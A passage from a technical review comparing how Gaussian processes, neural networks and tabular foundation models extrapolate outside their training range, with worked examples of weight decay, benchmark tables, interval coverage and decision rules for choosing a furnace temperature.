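Fitting a linear model with weight decay is the same as finding the most probable weights, assuming normal noise with variance σ² and a normal prior with variance τ² on each weight. In this notation, TU Delft's *Learning and Model Selection* gives the strength of the weight decay as λ = σ²/τ². Stronger weight decay therefore means assuming more noise or smaller weights. The noise variance σ² plays the same role in a GP, as Cho and colleagues point out.

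Take a straight line with slope w through 160 °C, with the trials again half a step on either side. The quantity to minimise is

2(1 − w/2)² + λw²

The minimum is at a slope of w = 1/(0.5 + λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay the slope is 2, and the line predicts 100 percent at 210 °C. With λ = 0.5 the slope is 1 and the prediction is 75 percent. The slope stays positive for any finite λ, so the predictions still rise with temperature. The penalty also worsens the fit at the trials, where the predictions with λ = 0.5 are 45 and 55 percent instead of 40 and 60.

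λ determines the prediction but not the error bar. A noise variance of 0.01 with a weight variance of 0.02 gives λ = 0.5, and so does a noise variance of 0.5 with a weight variance of 1. In the Bayesian version of the model, the standard deviation at 210 °C is 2.5 percentage points with the first pair and 18 with the second. A user who chose λ because it predicted well would have no basis for choosing between these two error bars.

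In a ReLU network, weight decay penalises the size of the slope rather than its square. Each unit's slope is the product of its input and output weights, and the smallest sum of squared weights that gives a slope s is 2|s|. If the network's constants are not penalised, the best slope between the two trials is 2 − 2λ. This is 1 at λ = 0.5, as for the straight line, but it reaches zero at λ = 1, where the straight line still has a slope of 0.67.

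Weight decay may also leave the prediction at 210 °C undetermined. One ReLU unit can rise indefinitely from 150 °C, while another, with the signs of both weights reversed, can rise until 170 °C and then stay flat. With λ = 0.5, both fit the trials equally well and have the same penalty, but at 210 °C the first predicts 75 percent and the second 55 percent.

Early stopping, which means ending training before the error has stopped falling, has much the same effect as weight decay in the linear case. If gradient descent on half the squared error starts from a slope of zero and uses a step size η, the slope after t steps is

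2 [1 − (1 − η/2)ᵗ]

With η = 0.1, the slope is about 1 after 14 steps, and the predicted yield at 210 °C is 76 percent. After 100 steps, the slope is almost 2 and the predicted yield is nearly 100 percent. A real network starts from a random function instead of a flat line, so stopping early also leaves more of that function in the prediction. Users usually stop training when the error on held-out rows stops falling. In a table of a dozen trials, two or three held-out rows may therefore determine the slope.

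### Random seeds and Bayesian networks

A network's random seed fixes its starting weights. As with the ensembles described earlier, agreement between networks trained from different seeds may be very weak evidence that their predictions are right, especially on small tables. Li and colleagues trained ten networks from different starts on an artificial problem with five inputs and found that their weights were more alike when trained on fewer points. In a separate test, smaller training sets could narrow an ensemble's error bars. The proposed explanation is that a small table gives a smoother training error, with fewer distinct solutions for the networks to settle into.

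The prior variance and noise variance, which together set the strength of weight decay, also affect a Bayesian network's error bars. Li and colleagues set each to 0.1, 1 or 10 in the test on four data points described earlier. A small prior variance made the uncertainty collapse. With a large noise variance, the curves fitted the points poorly and the error bars hardly narrowed near them. A GP's signal variance and noise variance have similar effects.

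Settings with low noise variance and high prior variance tended to work best on three artificial optimisation problems, but this didn't hold everywhere. Li and colleagues ran an automated search over 200 network designs for three problems, two of them practical.

| Problem | Noise variance chosen | Prior variance chosen | Ratio (λ in the linear case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone coverage | 26.3 | 0.54 | 49 |
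| Pest control | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Artificial test function (DTLZ5) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The outcomes had a variance of 1, so a noise variance of 26.3 can't describe the actual noise. It probably just makes the network smoother. A noise variance chosen for performance therefore can't safely be treated as the scatter between repeated runs, even though the error bars depend on it. The search helped a lot on pest control and little on phone coverage, and it needed far more trials than an engineer could realistically run.

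### Why validation inside the range is not enough

Cross-validation, which keeps the settings that best predict held-out rows, is the usual alternative to the marginal likelihood and the standard way to choose weight decay for ordinary networks. Williams warns that leave-one-out cross-validation based on squared errors can't set the overall scale of a GP's kernel. Multiplying both the signal variance and the noise variance by four doubles the error bars but leaves every prediction unchanged. Scoring the probability of each held-out outcome avoids this problem.

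A bigger limitation is that the held-out rows usually lie inside the training range. The two ReLU units that predict 75 and 55 percent at 210 °C follow the same line from 150 to 170 °C, so even a thousand held-out runs in that range could not distinguish them. The marginal likelihood has the same limitation because it scores only the outcomes at the trials, and its only information about 210 °C comes from the kernel.

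Small tables also leave few rows for validation. Li and colleagues chose network settings by training on a random 80 percent of the rows and testing on the other 20 percent. Many of their problems began with ten rows, so at first they compared nine combinations of prior and noise variance on only two rows.

Validation for extrapolation has to imitate the predictions the user wants to make. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains that random folds are suitable when the training points are spread randomly over the area of interest, while folds made of blocks of neighbouring points are better for extrapolation. It recommends choosing folds so that the distances from held-out points to their nearest training points match those in the real task.

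An engineer can also split the test by direction, because a single average over all held-out runs might hide a failure in one direction. *Skaling* (2026), which fits formulas for the error of language models, scores predictions separately for held-out points inside the range, larger models, more data, and both together. An engineer who varied temperature and run length could do the same with the hottest runs, the longest runs, and the runs that were both.

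Unlike random folds, leaving out the edge of the data shows whether a setting continues the trend too far or drops it too soon, and how quickly its errors grow compared with its error bars. If the engineer had trials from 100 to 170 °C, training on those up to 130 °C and predicting the yield at 170 °C would test a jump of 40 degrees, the same as from 170 to 210 °C. A setting that passed would deserve more trust, though the furnace might still behave differently above 170 °C.

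Such a test is impossible with trials only between 150 and 170 °C, because the jump to 210 °C is twice as long as the whole range. The alternative is to extend the range gradually, as *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) does for a diffusion problem with a known exact solution. It trains a network on the middle of the range, predicts one step outside, and compares the result with the exact solution. It continues only if the error is acceptable, adding the prediction to the data for the next step.

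The engineer has no exact solution to check against, so each check takes a day of furnace time. The measured yield should go in the table instead of the prediction. A run at 180 °C would still be informative because the predictions differ there. The straight line predicts 70 percent, the GP with a 20-degree length-scale and little noise predicts 64, and a network that levels off at the last trial predicts 60. If repeated runs scatter by only about one percentage point, a single result could rule out at least one of these predictions, but it could not rule out a peak at 195 °C.

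## Accuracy and error bars measured outside the training range

A run at 180 °C would test the predictions for one furnace. Researchers can test predictions for hundreds of tables by hiding outcomes they already know, training models on the other rows and scoring the predictions. In some of these studies the hidden rows have inputs outside the training range, as in the engineer's case, and in others they have outcomes outside it. Most of the studies score only the point predictions, so there is much less evidence about error bars.

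### How the models compare inside the range

Two models may already differ inside the training range, so results there provide a baseline for judging a gap outside it. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* compares a Gaussian process with TabPFN-2.5 on six artificial functions and two real tables, with all test rows inside the training range. Each result is the median over 20 random training sets.

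Neither model was better on both functions. On the Griewank function, a wide bowl with small ripples, the GP trained on 100 rows with ten inputs had a typical error of 0.01 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.51 for TabPFN. On the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, the GP's error with 400 rows was 0.34 and TabPFN's was 0.11. The GP used the same default kernel for both functions, and it did considerably better on the Rosenbrock function with a different kernel.

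The study also scores the intervals. For a 95 percent interval, the interval score is

width + 40 × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

and lower is better. A narrow interval scores well only if it rarely misses, or misses by very little. The buckling problem mentioned earlier shows why errors and intervals need separate scores. All the numbers are in standard deviations of the outcome.

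| Training rows and noise | Model | Typical error | Interval width | Penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, low | GP | 0.174 | 0.044 | 1.523 | 1.567 |
| 40, low | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.419 | 0.655 | 0.001 | 0.656 |
| 40, higher | GP | 0.304 | 0.203 | 3.181 | 3.384 |
| 40, higher | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.323 | 0.997 | 0.037 | 1.035 |
| 160, low | GP | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
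| 160, low | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.097 | 0.153 | 0.002 | 0.155 |
| 160, higher | GP | 0.078 | 0.215 | 0.145 | 0.360 |
| 160, higher | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.231 | 0.430 | 0.039 | 0.469 |

With 40 rows and low noise, the GP's typical error was less than half of TabPFN's, but its interval score was more than twice as bad. Dividing the score's penalty for outcomes outside the interval by 40 shows that outcomes lay 0.038 outside the GP's intervals on average, which is almost the width of the intervals. With 160 rows, the GP had both the smaller error and the better score.

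### Intervals beyond a line, a parabola, a step and a zigzag

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the intervals of a GP and of TabPFN's second version contain the outcome far from the data. They placed 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true function was a line (x), a parabola (x²), a step from 0 to 1, or a zigzag of four straight pieces. They then predicted from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.1, and repeated this with 100 new tables for each function. The furthest predictions lie 1.75 training-range widths beyond the edge of the data. The engineer's jump from 170 to 210 °C is slightly longer, at twice the width of the engineer's training range.

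The table gives the coverage of 95 percent intervals outside the training range and their average width.

| Function and number of points | GP coverage | GP width | TabPFN coverage | TabPFN width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 11 | 56 percent | 2.4 | 93 percent | 5.1 |
| Line, 31 | 72 percent | 2.0 | 98 percent | 5.9 |
| Parabola, 11 | 4 percent | 0.8 | 43 percent | 8.5 |
| Parabola, 31 | 8 percent | 1.9 | 68 percent | 11.9 |
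| Step, 11 | 94 percent | 2.3 | 100 percent | 3.4 |
| Step, 31 | 100 percent | 2.4 | 100 percent | 3.8 |
| Zigzag, 11 | 30 percent | 0.4 | 100 percent | 2.5 |
| Zigzag, 31 | 53 percent | 0.9 | 100 percent | 5.0 |

About 70 of the test positions lie outside the training range, so 4 percent coverage means the GP's intervals contained the parabola at roughly three of them. If those were the positions nearest the training range, the intervals stopped containing the parabola within 0.2 of the last training point. On the same assumption, TabPFN's intervals contained the parabola as far as about x = 2.5 with 11 training points and x = 3.4 with 31.

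TabPFN's point predictions were also wrong for both the line and the parabola, because they stayed near the last observed outcome. Its coverage was high because its intervals were wide. For the line, the intervals were on average more than twice as wide as the range of the training outcomes, which is about two units.

Ordinary linear regression shows how much of this width comes from not knowing the shape of the function. Someone who knew that the relation was a straight line, and knew the noise, could fit the 11 points and give a 95 percent interval 0.94 wide at x = 4.5. Someone who knew that it was a parabola would need an interval 6.7 wide there, which is still narrower than TabPFN's average and is centred correctly. TabPFN isn't given the shape, so wide intervals are reasonable. An engineer would see from them that almost any value is possible, which is a more useful warning than a narrow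 interval in the wrong place.

### Why the GP's intervals were too narrow

The GP in this test had a prior mean of zero and a choice of four kernels: squared-exponential, Matérn, periodic, and the sum of the first two. None of these can represent a lasting trend. A linear kernel would probably have solved the problem with the line, and the parabola would have needed a quadratic kernel. At x = 3 the parabola's true value is 9, but a zero-mean GP's prediction has usually returned to zero by then.

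Including the periodic kernel may have done more harm than leaving out a linear one. On the zigzag with 11 points, the GP's intervals were 0.44 wide outside the training range and 0.38 wide inside it. A squared-exponential or Matérn kernel would have widened them far more, because the function varies between −0.5 and 1 and the intervals should eventually reflect all of that variation. A GP with a periodic kernel treats the data as one cycle of a repeating pattern, so it predicts further cycles with almost the same confidence. The periodic kernel was probably chosen for many of these tables because it gave the highest marginal likelihood. A parabola between −1 and 1 also looks like one cycle of a wave, which could explain why the intervals were so narrow there too.

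The GP's noise setting was also a problem. Zhang and colleagues used the marginal likelihood to choose the noise standard deviation from 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and the true value was 0.1. Even if the function were known exactly, a 95 percent interval for noisy outcomes would have to be 0.39 wide. For the line with 11 points, the GP's intervals inside the training range averaged only 0.32. If they include the noise, as they should, the setting must have been 0.05 for more than a third of the tables. The GP's coverage inside the range was between 71 and 80 percent with 11 points and between 82 and 90 percent with 31, while TabPFN's was between 94 and 99 percent throughout.

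Averaging over several kernels and noise settings, as described earlier, would have widened the intervals, mostly outside the data, where the kernels disagree.

The GP did much better with more data and no extrapolation. On five real tables with 1,000 training rows each, its 95 percent intervals covered 93.8 percent of the true values. TabPFN's intervals covered 95.2 percent and were 14 percent narrower on average.

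These results look worse for GPs than the simulations by Cho, Kim and Hazlett, in which coverage for random quadratics fell only to about 75 percent. But those simulations extrapolated by at most half the width of the training range, and they fixed the signal variance instead of estimating it. Few experts would choose a zero-mean GP without a trend for a relation that might be a parabola. Many users choose a model by marginal likelihood, however, and they could realistically get coverage this low.

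### Physical equations with inputs outside the training range

That test included no ordinary networks, but *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* tests three, along with a GP, a tree method, a linear model and four pretrained networks. The researchers generated tables from 316 equations: 120 standard physics formulas, 111 formulas rewritten in unusual forms, and 85 with invented terms. Each training table had 50, 200 or 2,000 rows, with random errors of 0, 1 or 10 percent of the outcome.

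The test rows come from a shell around the training data. If an input's training range has midpoint c and half-width w, its test values run from c − 2w to c + 2w, and the researchers discarded any row that had every input inside its training range. For the furnace, the shell would cover 140 to 150 °C and 170 to 180 °C, so no single input goes far beyond its range. But in a typical test row for an equation with four inputs, about two inputs are outside their ranges, and a model needs to get their combined effect right.

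The GP had a squared-exponential kernel and a learned noise level. The ordinary networks included a plain multilayer network; RealMLP, a version with carefully chosen default settings; and TabM, an efficient ensemble. The researchers ran these models and the other conventional ones with default settings, with tuning, and with tuning plus a combination of several fits. They ran each pretrained network once with a single pass and once with an average of eight passes. They ranked the resulting 26 entries by squared error for every equation and setting.

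With 2,000 rows and test points in the shell, TabPFN-3 had an average rank of 8.47 over 314 equations. The tuned and combined GP came next among the leading models, at 9.85. It was the best conventional entry, ahead of all three ordinary networks, the trees and the linear model. This is some of the most direct evidence that GPs outperform ordinary networks outside the training range, at least when the relation is a smooth formula and the shell is close to the data.

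But the lead is small. A random order would give each entry an average rank of 13.5, so even TabPFN-3 was often well down the list. Ranks also don't show how large the errors are. The researchers found that the order changed more in the shell than in any other comparison and that the models tended to fail in similar ways, so a better rank there may only mean a slightly less bad prediction.

Tuning the conventional models probably did little to help them extrapolate, because the rows used to choose their settings all lay inside the training range. For each model, tuning compared 25 random settings and kept the one that did best on a held-out fifth of the training rows. With 50 training rows, this also left only 40 for fitting, while the pretrained networks used all 50.

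The study measured interval coverage only inside the training range, so it can't show whether TabPFN-3's error bars in the shell were better than the GP's.

### An oscillation that no model continues

The same researchers tested the models on a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring whose swings die away. They gave each model 200 noise-free measurements between times 0 and 2 and asked for predictions up to time 6. The last prediction is past the end of the training range by twice the range's width, as in the engineer's jump.

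Every model tested, including the GP, settled on a constant soon after the data ended. The tree method CatBoost repeated the last value. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 moved towards the resting position within about half a cycle. The real weight eventually stops there, so their average error over a long enough forecast could be low even though they missed every remaining swing. TabDPT, a network pretrained on real tables, continued the motion for about a quarter of a cycle before flattening out.

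Beyond the data, TabICLv2's predicted probabilities formed wave-like bands, which suggest that it gave probability to several separate outcomes but not that it had learned when each would occur. To test the timing, the researchers slid the true curve along the time axis to 201 positions and measured how much predicted probability lay along it at each one. The true position should have scored best if a model had learned the timing of the swings, but it ranked 98th for TabICLv2 and 157th for TabPFN-3.

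The user's knowledge would help a GP a great deal here. The GP in the test had only a squared-exponential kernel. Multiplying that kernel by a periodic one would probably have let the GP continue the motion for a while.

### Outcomes above the training maximum

A user looking for a record yield often cares more about unusually high outcomes than about unfamiliar inputs. *TabularMath* tests how well models predict such outcomes, using tables generated from maths problems, including 100 tables from a collection of school word problems. In the main comparison, each model trained on the 102 rows with the lowest outcomes in a table and predicted the 26 with the highest. In the word-problem tables, 96 percent of the test outcomes were above every training outcome, but 82 percent of the test rows had all their main inputs within the training range.

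The table includes two ordinary neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and xRFM, a kernel method that learns features. It does not include a GP. An answer counts as exact if it is correct after rounding to a whole number. R² compares a model's errors with those from always guessing the average test outcome. A real user would not know that average, so a negative R² is not as bad as it sounds.

| Method | Exact answers, random test rows | Exact answers, highest outcomes | Median R², highest outcomes |
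|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 39.5 percent | 7.8 percent | 0.76 |
| TabPFN, second version | 25.3 percent | 3.8 percent | −1.34 |
| TabM | 9.8 percent | 0.3 percent | −1.18 |
| RealMLP | 4.0 percent | 0.3 percent | −4.35 |
| xRFM | 7.0 percent | 0.4 percent | −2.99 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 5.2 percent | 0.0 percent | −4.06 |
| Always the highest training outcome | 1.0 percent | 3.9 percent | −1.67 |
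| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0 percent | 38.0 percent | 0.94 |
| PySR (formula search) | 81.9 percent | 76.1 percent | 1.00 |

The ordinary networks did poorly. By median R², TabM did slightly better than always guessing the highest training outcome, and RealMLP did much worse. Trained on about a hundred rows, neither showed much sign of continuing a trend to higher outcomes. The theorem on straight-line predictions doesn't imply that they would, because it applies to inputs far outside the data, and most inputs in this test resembled the training inputs.

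TabM's median R² on the highest outcomes became positive when the whole table had 512 rows and reached 0.46 with 2,048. With enough data, an ordinary network may therefore learn a trend that a pretrained one already follows on a much smaller table.

The two versions of TabPFN differ more from each other than the older one differs from TabM, so results for one version don't represent pretrained networks in general. The intervals Zhang and colleagues measured came from the older version. Increasing the table from 32 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN-2.5's share of exact answers from 16 to 62 percent on random test rows, but only from 3.0 to 8.2 percent on the highest outcomes.

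Simple formulas did far better when they matched the rule. In 14 of the tables, the outcome was a linear function of the main inputs. On these, ordinary least squares correctly predicted all of the highest outcomes, compared with 34 percent for TabPFN-2.5, 2 percent for TabM and 0.5 percent for RealMLP.

Part of that gap comes from the design. Least squares and the other formula methods received only the main inputs, while the networks and trees also received derived columns such as logarithms, signs and whether a number was odd or even. The tables had 45 columns on average, which is a lot for 102 rows. The outcomes also contain no noise and follow an exact program, so a formula search can find the exact rule. A furnace is unlikely to follow such a simple rule, but trying a simple formula first would still take the engineer very little effort.

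### Chemical content from infrared light

*Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (Reiter, Cornet and colleagues, 2026) tests TabPFN-2.5 on 54 tables of noisy chemical measurements. Each table relates a sample's near-infrared spectrum to a property such as its protein or moisture content. The typical table had about 400 samples and 1,000 columns, one for each wavelength. In 23 of the tables, some test outcomes fell outside the training range.

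When the researchers also searched for a good way to clean up the spectra, TabPFN had the best average rank over all test samples, 1.8 out of six. Ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay, was second at 3.1. Partial least squares, the standard method in this field, was fifth at 4.1. It combines the many correlated columns into a few and then fits a linear model to them. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all along the spectrum, was last at 4.6.

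When outcomes fell outside the training range, every other method became less accurate relative to partial least squares. Ridge regression and TabPFN with cleaned spectra stayed closest to it, while the convolutional network, the trees and TabPFN with raw spectra fell further behind. This is probably because a substance absorbs light roughly in proportion to its concentration, so a linear method has nearly the right form for extrapolating.

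The result is weak evidence about ordinary networks in general. The convolutional network's last unit is a sigmoid, so its predictions can't go above 1 or below 0 however strong the trend is. A network with an unrestricted output might have done better or overshot. The researchers also did limited tuning on this network and could not train it at all on some of the smallest tables.

Reiter and colleagues gave the linear methods an advantage by comparing many more combinations of settings and spectral corrections for them than for TabPFN. They included no GP, and they scored only point predictions on the out-of-range samples.

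### Groups and compositions left out of training

New conditions can also be unfamiliar without any single value being extreme. In a mild case, only the proportions of different kinds of rows change. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a table of 1,030 concrete mixes by resampling the test rows so that mixes with little cement became more common. The mean squared error was 4.95 for TabPFN, 7.80 for tuned trees and 61.1 for kernel ridge regression, even though the regularisation for kernel ridge regression was chosen using the test outcomes. Kernel ridge regression gives the same point predictions as a zero-mean GP with matching settings. It used a basic squared-exponential kernel here, so a GP with a separate length-scale for each ingredient could have done much better.

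*Beyond IID* (2026), by Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, compared 11 models on 142 real tables. Some tables had random test rows, some had test rows from later time periods, and some had test rows from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. The pretrained networks did best on small tables and random test rows, but they fell behind tuned ordinary networks and trees on new groups. Only two of the table properties the researchers analyzed had a statistically significant effect on the rank of the best pretrained network: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from new groups.

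This is better evidence for ordinary networks than *TabularMath* provides, because the tables come from real applications. But the result depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Their standard procedure removes or recodes the column that identifies the group, and TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when they skipped this step. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which gives them an interest in the results, though this one is unfavorable to their product. The comparison did not include a GP or test error bars.

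The same study shows why an ordinary benchmark is a poor guide to how models perform on new groups. For two of the grouped tables, the researchers also scored the models on random test rows. About a quarter of all pairs of models changed order between random rows and new groups on one table, and a fifth did on the other. A user who picked the best model on random rows could easily have picked the wrong one for a new hospital.

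Few studies in materials research directly compare GPs with networks on unfamiliar groups and also check the error bars, though the field seems a natural place to do so because chemists often look for compositions unlike the known ones. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that few earlier studies had tested methods for estimating uncertainty under realistic shifts of this kind. The turbulence test described earlier is still one of the closest comparisons, but its training set was far larger than a small table.

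Others could copy the design of *SPARC* (2026) for such a comparison. The study uses 462 measurements of catalysts for producing oxygen from water. It trains on the 406 with the three lowest cobalt levels and tests on the 56 with the four highest, so the test moves in a direction a chemist might want to explore. The predictor is a weighted mixture of three GPs. The weights depend on how well each GP predicts held-out rows with cobalt levels seen in training, so they may favour the wrong GP at higher levels. The study also leaves out each cobalt level in turn, but one level has a single measurement, so coverage there can only be 0 or 100 percent.

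With very few measurements, the choice of prior mean can matter more than these differences between models. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) ranked untested alloys after only five measurements. A GP with a constant prior mean had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Using a ready-made network as the prior mean raised this to 0.69, and the GP with the constant mean needed about 50 measurements to catch up. Once all the available measurements were used, the choice of mean no longer made a difference. This experiment did not test predictions outside the training range, where extra measurements from inside the range would do less to correct a poor prior mean.

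## How extrapolation changes the recommended choice

Differences in accuracy and coverage matter to the engineer only if they change which temperature to run. Suppose the engineer can now choose any setting from 150 to 250 °C, so x runs from 0 to 5. Yields must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so the outcome is now the profit from a run, which has no such limits. In the same units as before, the run at 150 °C made −1 and the run at 170 °C made +1.

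### Four decision rules

A decision rule turns predictions into a choice. Write μ(x) for a model's predicted mean at x and sd(x) for its standard deviation.

The simplest rule is to pick the setting with the highest μ(x). As Frazier (2018) explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, this is the right choice for someone who has no trials left and is risk-neutral, which means valuing a gamble at its average payoff. A cautious rule is to pick the setting with the highest μ(x) − 2 sd(x), which penalizes uncertainty, while an exploratory rule uses μ(x) + 2 sd(x), which rewards it.

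The fourth rule, expected improvement, asks how much a trial would raise the best result so far, on average:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − best)]

A result below the current best counts as zero, because the engineer can always go back to the better setting. With Δ = μ(x) − best, a bell-curve prediction gives

EI(x) = Δ Φ(Δ/sd) + sd φ(Δ/sd)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. At 250 °C, where the GP with a 20-degree length-scale predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16 percent chance of beating the current best of 1, and the expected improvement is 0.08. At 184 °C, where it peaks, it is 0.44.

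With a noise variance of 0.01, this GP recommends x = 1.54 (181 °C) under the highest-mean rule, 1.15 (173 °C) under the cautious rule and about 2.1 (192 °C) under the exploratory rule. The choice of rule therefore changes the recommendation by less than 20 °C. The network that continues the line 2x − 1 recommends the limit, 250 °C, and would do so wherever the engineer set the limit, because a rising straight line is always highest there.

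Adding error bars to the network may not change this. If an ensemble's slopes have a standard deviation of s, its cautious score beyond 170 °C is

2x − 1 − 2s(x − 1)

which keeps rising with x unless s is greater than 1. The two networks with a Bayesian last layer, which made identical predictions earlier, show how much can depend on this. The cautious rule sends the engineer to 250 °C with the one-unit network and to about 177 °C with the two-unit network.

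A GP can also lead to choosing the temperature limit, 250 °C. With the added linear kernel, its mean prediction is still rising there, so the highest-mean rule gives 250 °C, while the cautious rule gives about 174 °C.

### What the choices earn

Two possible truths fit both trials exactly. One is the straight line, y = 2x − 1. The other is a hump that peaks at 180 °C:

y = 1.25 − (x − 1.5)²

The table scores each choice under both, using the settings before rounding.

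| Model and rule | x | Profit if the line is true | Profit if the hump is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP, cautious | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| GP, highest mean | 1.54 | 2.09 | 1.25 |
| GP, expected improvement | 1.67 | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| GP, exploratory | 2.11 | 3.21 | 0.88 |
| Straight-line network, highest mean | 5 | 9 | −11 |

Let p be the probability that the line is true, and suppose the hump is the only alternative. Compared with the GP's highest-mean choice, the network's choice gains 6.91 if the line is true and loses 12.25 if the hump is. It therefore has the higher expected profit only if

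6.91p > 12.25(1 − p)

which means p has to be above about 0.64. Two trials can't tell the engineer whether it is, because both curves pass through both points.

The break-even probability depends heavily on the upper limit. If the engineer rules out temperatures above 210 °C, the network's choice earns 5 or −1 and is better than the GP's whenever p is above 0.44. With a limit of 190 °C, the break-even probability falls to 0.21. Setting a sensible limit may protect the engineer more than switching models would.

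An engineer who can put a probability on the two curves shouldn't follow either model, though. Maximising the expected profit directly gives

x = 1.5 + p/(1 − p)

up to the limit of 5. At p = 0.64, where the network's and the GP's choices are about equally good, each has an expected profit of about 1.8. The best setting is then x = 3.28, or 216 °C, with an expected profit of about 2.9. The GP stops too early because it returns to a default that neither curve follows, and the network goes too far because it gives the hump no weight at all.

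Fitting a straight line can lead to a terrible choice of setting even when the data cover the whole range. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with a single input t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly to its maximum at t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. With unlimited noise-free data spread evenly over the range, the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of (1 + t₀)/2 times the maximum. For t₀ = 0.9 and a maximum of 1, the recommended choice is t = 1, where the line predicts 0.95 but the true outcome is zero. The average squared error over the whole range is only 0.03 because the line is badly wrong only in the last tenth, which is where its highest prediction lies.

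### A known alternative

Often the choice is whether to run the furnace at all. Suppose a customer offers to rent it for the day, for a guaranteed profit of 0.5.

With a noise variance of 0.01, the GP predicts 1.39 at its best setting, 181 °C, so the engineer should turn the customer down and run the furnace. With a noise variance of 1, the best setting is the same but the prediction falls to 0.40, so the engineer should take the rent. The recommendation changes at a noise variance of about 0.72, so it depends on a value that many users let the software choose. Weighting the two predictions by the probabilities calculated earlier, 29 percent for low noise and 71 percent for high noise, gives 0.69, which narrowly favours running the furnace.

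Regularisation has much less effect on the network's recommendation. A straight line with weight decay of strength λ predicts 4.5/(0.5 + λ) at 250 °C, which is above 0.5 until λ reaches 8.5. At that strength, the line predicts a profit of 0.06 at 170 °C, where the run made 1. The recommendation therefore stays at 250 °C even when the model treats nearly all of the observed difference as noise, because the long distance multiplies whatever slope remains.

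Far from the trials, the choice of prior mean determines whether the GP's highest-mean rule selects a setting or the rent. The default prior mean is 0, which is less than the rent, so the rule rejects every setting there. With a prior mean of 0.6, it would rank any of those settings above the rent.

Image networks' predictions tend to drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images, and Kang and colleagues used this deliberately. Their task paid +1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80 percent. They trained a network to predict the payoff of each action. In the training data, naming any given class paid −3.5 on average and declining paid 0. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions moved towards these averages, so it declined more often. An ordinary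 classifier almost never declined and earned much less on unfamiliar images. As shown earlier, a network on a table with few columns may not drift like this, so the engineer can't count on the same protection.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if every prediction is right on average, the highest is usually too high, because picking the maximum selects for overestimates as well as for good options. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

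Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated. This gap grows to 1.54 with 10 such options and 2.51 with 100.

The excess shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then often chosen for that value rather than for its estimation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that for three options spaced one error standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73 percent. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because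 of a mistake in the simulation.

A hundred temperatures between 150 and 250 °C are not a hundred independent options. Neighbouring settings share most of their error, which would normally reduce the excess. But extrapolation can increase it a great deal. Suppose temperature has no effect on profit, every setting is worth zero, and each trial has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer draws a straight line through the trials at 150 and 170 °C and picks the end of the range where the line is higher. If the line rises, the prediction at 250 °C is the average of the two trials plus 4.5 times the slope. If it falls, the prediction at 150 °C is the average plus half the size of the slope. The slope is the difference between two independent errors, so its average size is 1.13, and the expected prediction at the chosen setting is

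½ × (4.5 + 0.5) × 1.13 = 2.82

Two noisy trials and a straight line therefore produce a larger expected excess than picking the best of 100 independent estimates.

Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse affects the estimate but not necessarily the choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one can still be the best bet, even though the forecast of its value is too optimistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates choosing well from estimating what the winner is worth, and shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants. The engineer with a rental offer needs both, because the choice depends on whether the best setting is really worth more than 0.5.

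When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the choice suffers as well. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much a decision-maker can lose by choosing the highest prediction. Writing f̂ for the prediction and f for the truth, the loss is at most

min over x of [f(best) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

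The last term is the largest overestimate for any option, so one large overestimate can lead to a bad choice even if every other prediction is accurate. Underestimates do less harm, because the first term stays small as long as the prediction for at least one good option is roughly right.

If the hump is the truth, the loss from following the network's predictions equals this limit. The best possible profit is 1.25 and the highest prediction is 9, so the first term is −7.75. The largest overestimate is 20, at 250 °C, where the network predicts 9 and the truth is −11. The sum is 12.25, which is what the engineer loses by running at 250 °C instead of 180 °C.

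### When shrinkage corrects the excess

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior mean before comparing them. If the true values have mean m₀ and variance v across options, and an estimate's error has variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m₀ + v/(v + σ²) × (estimate − m₀)

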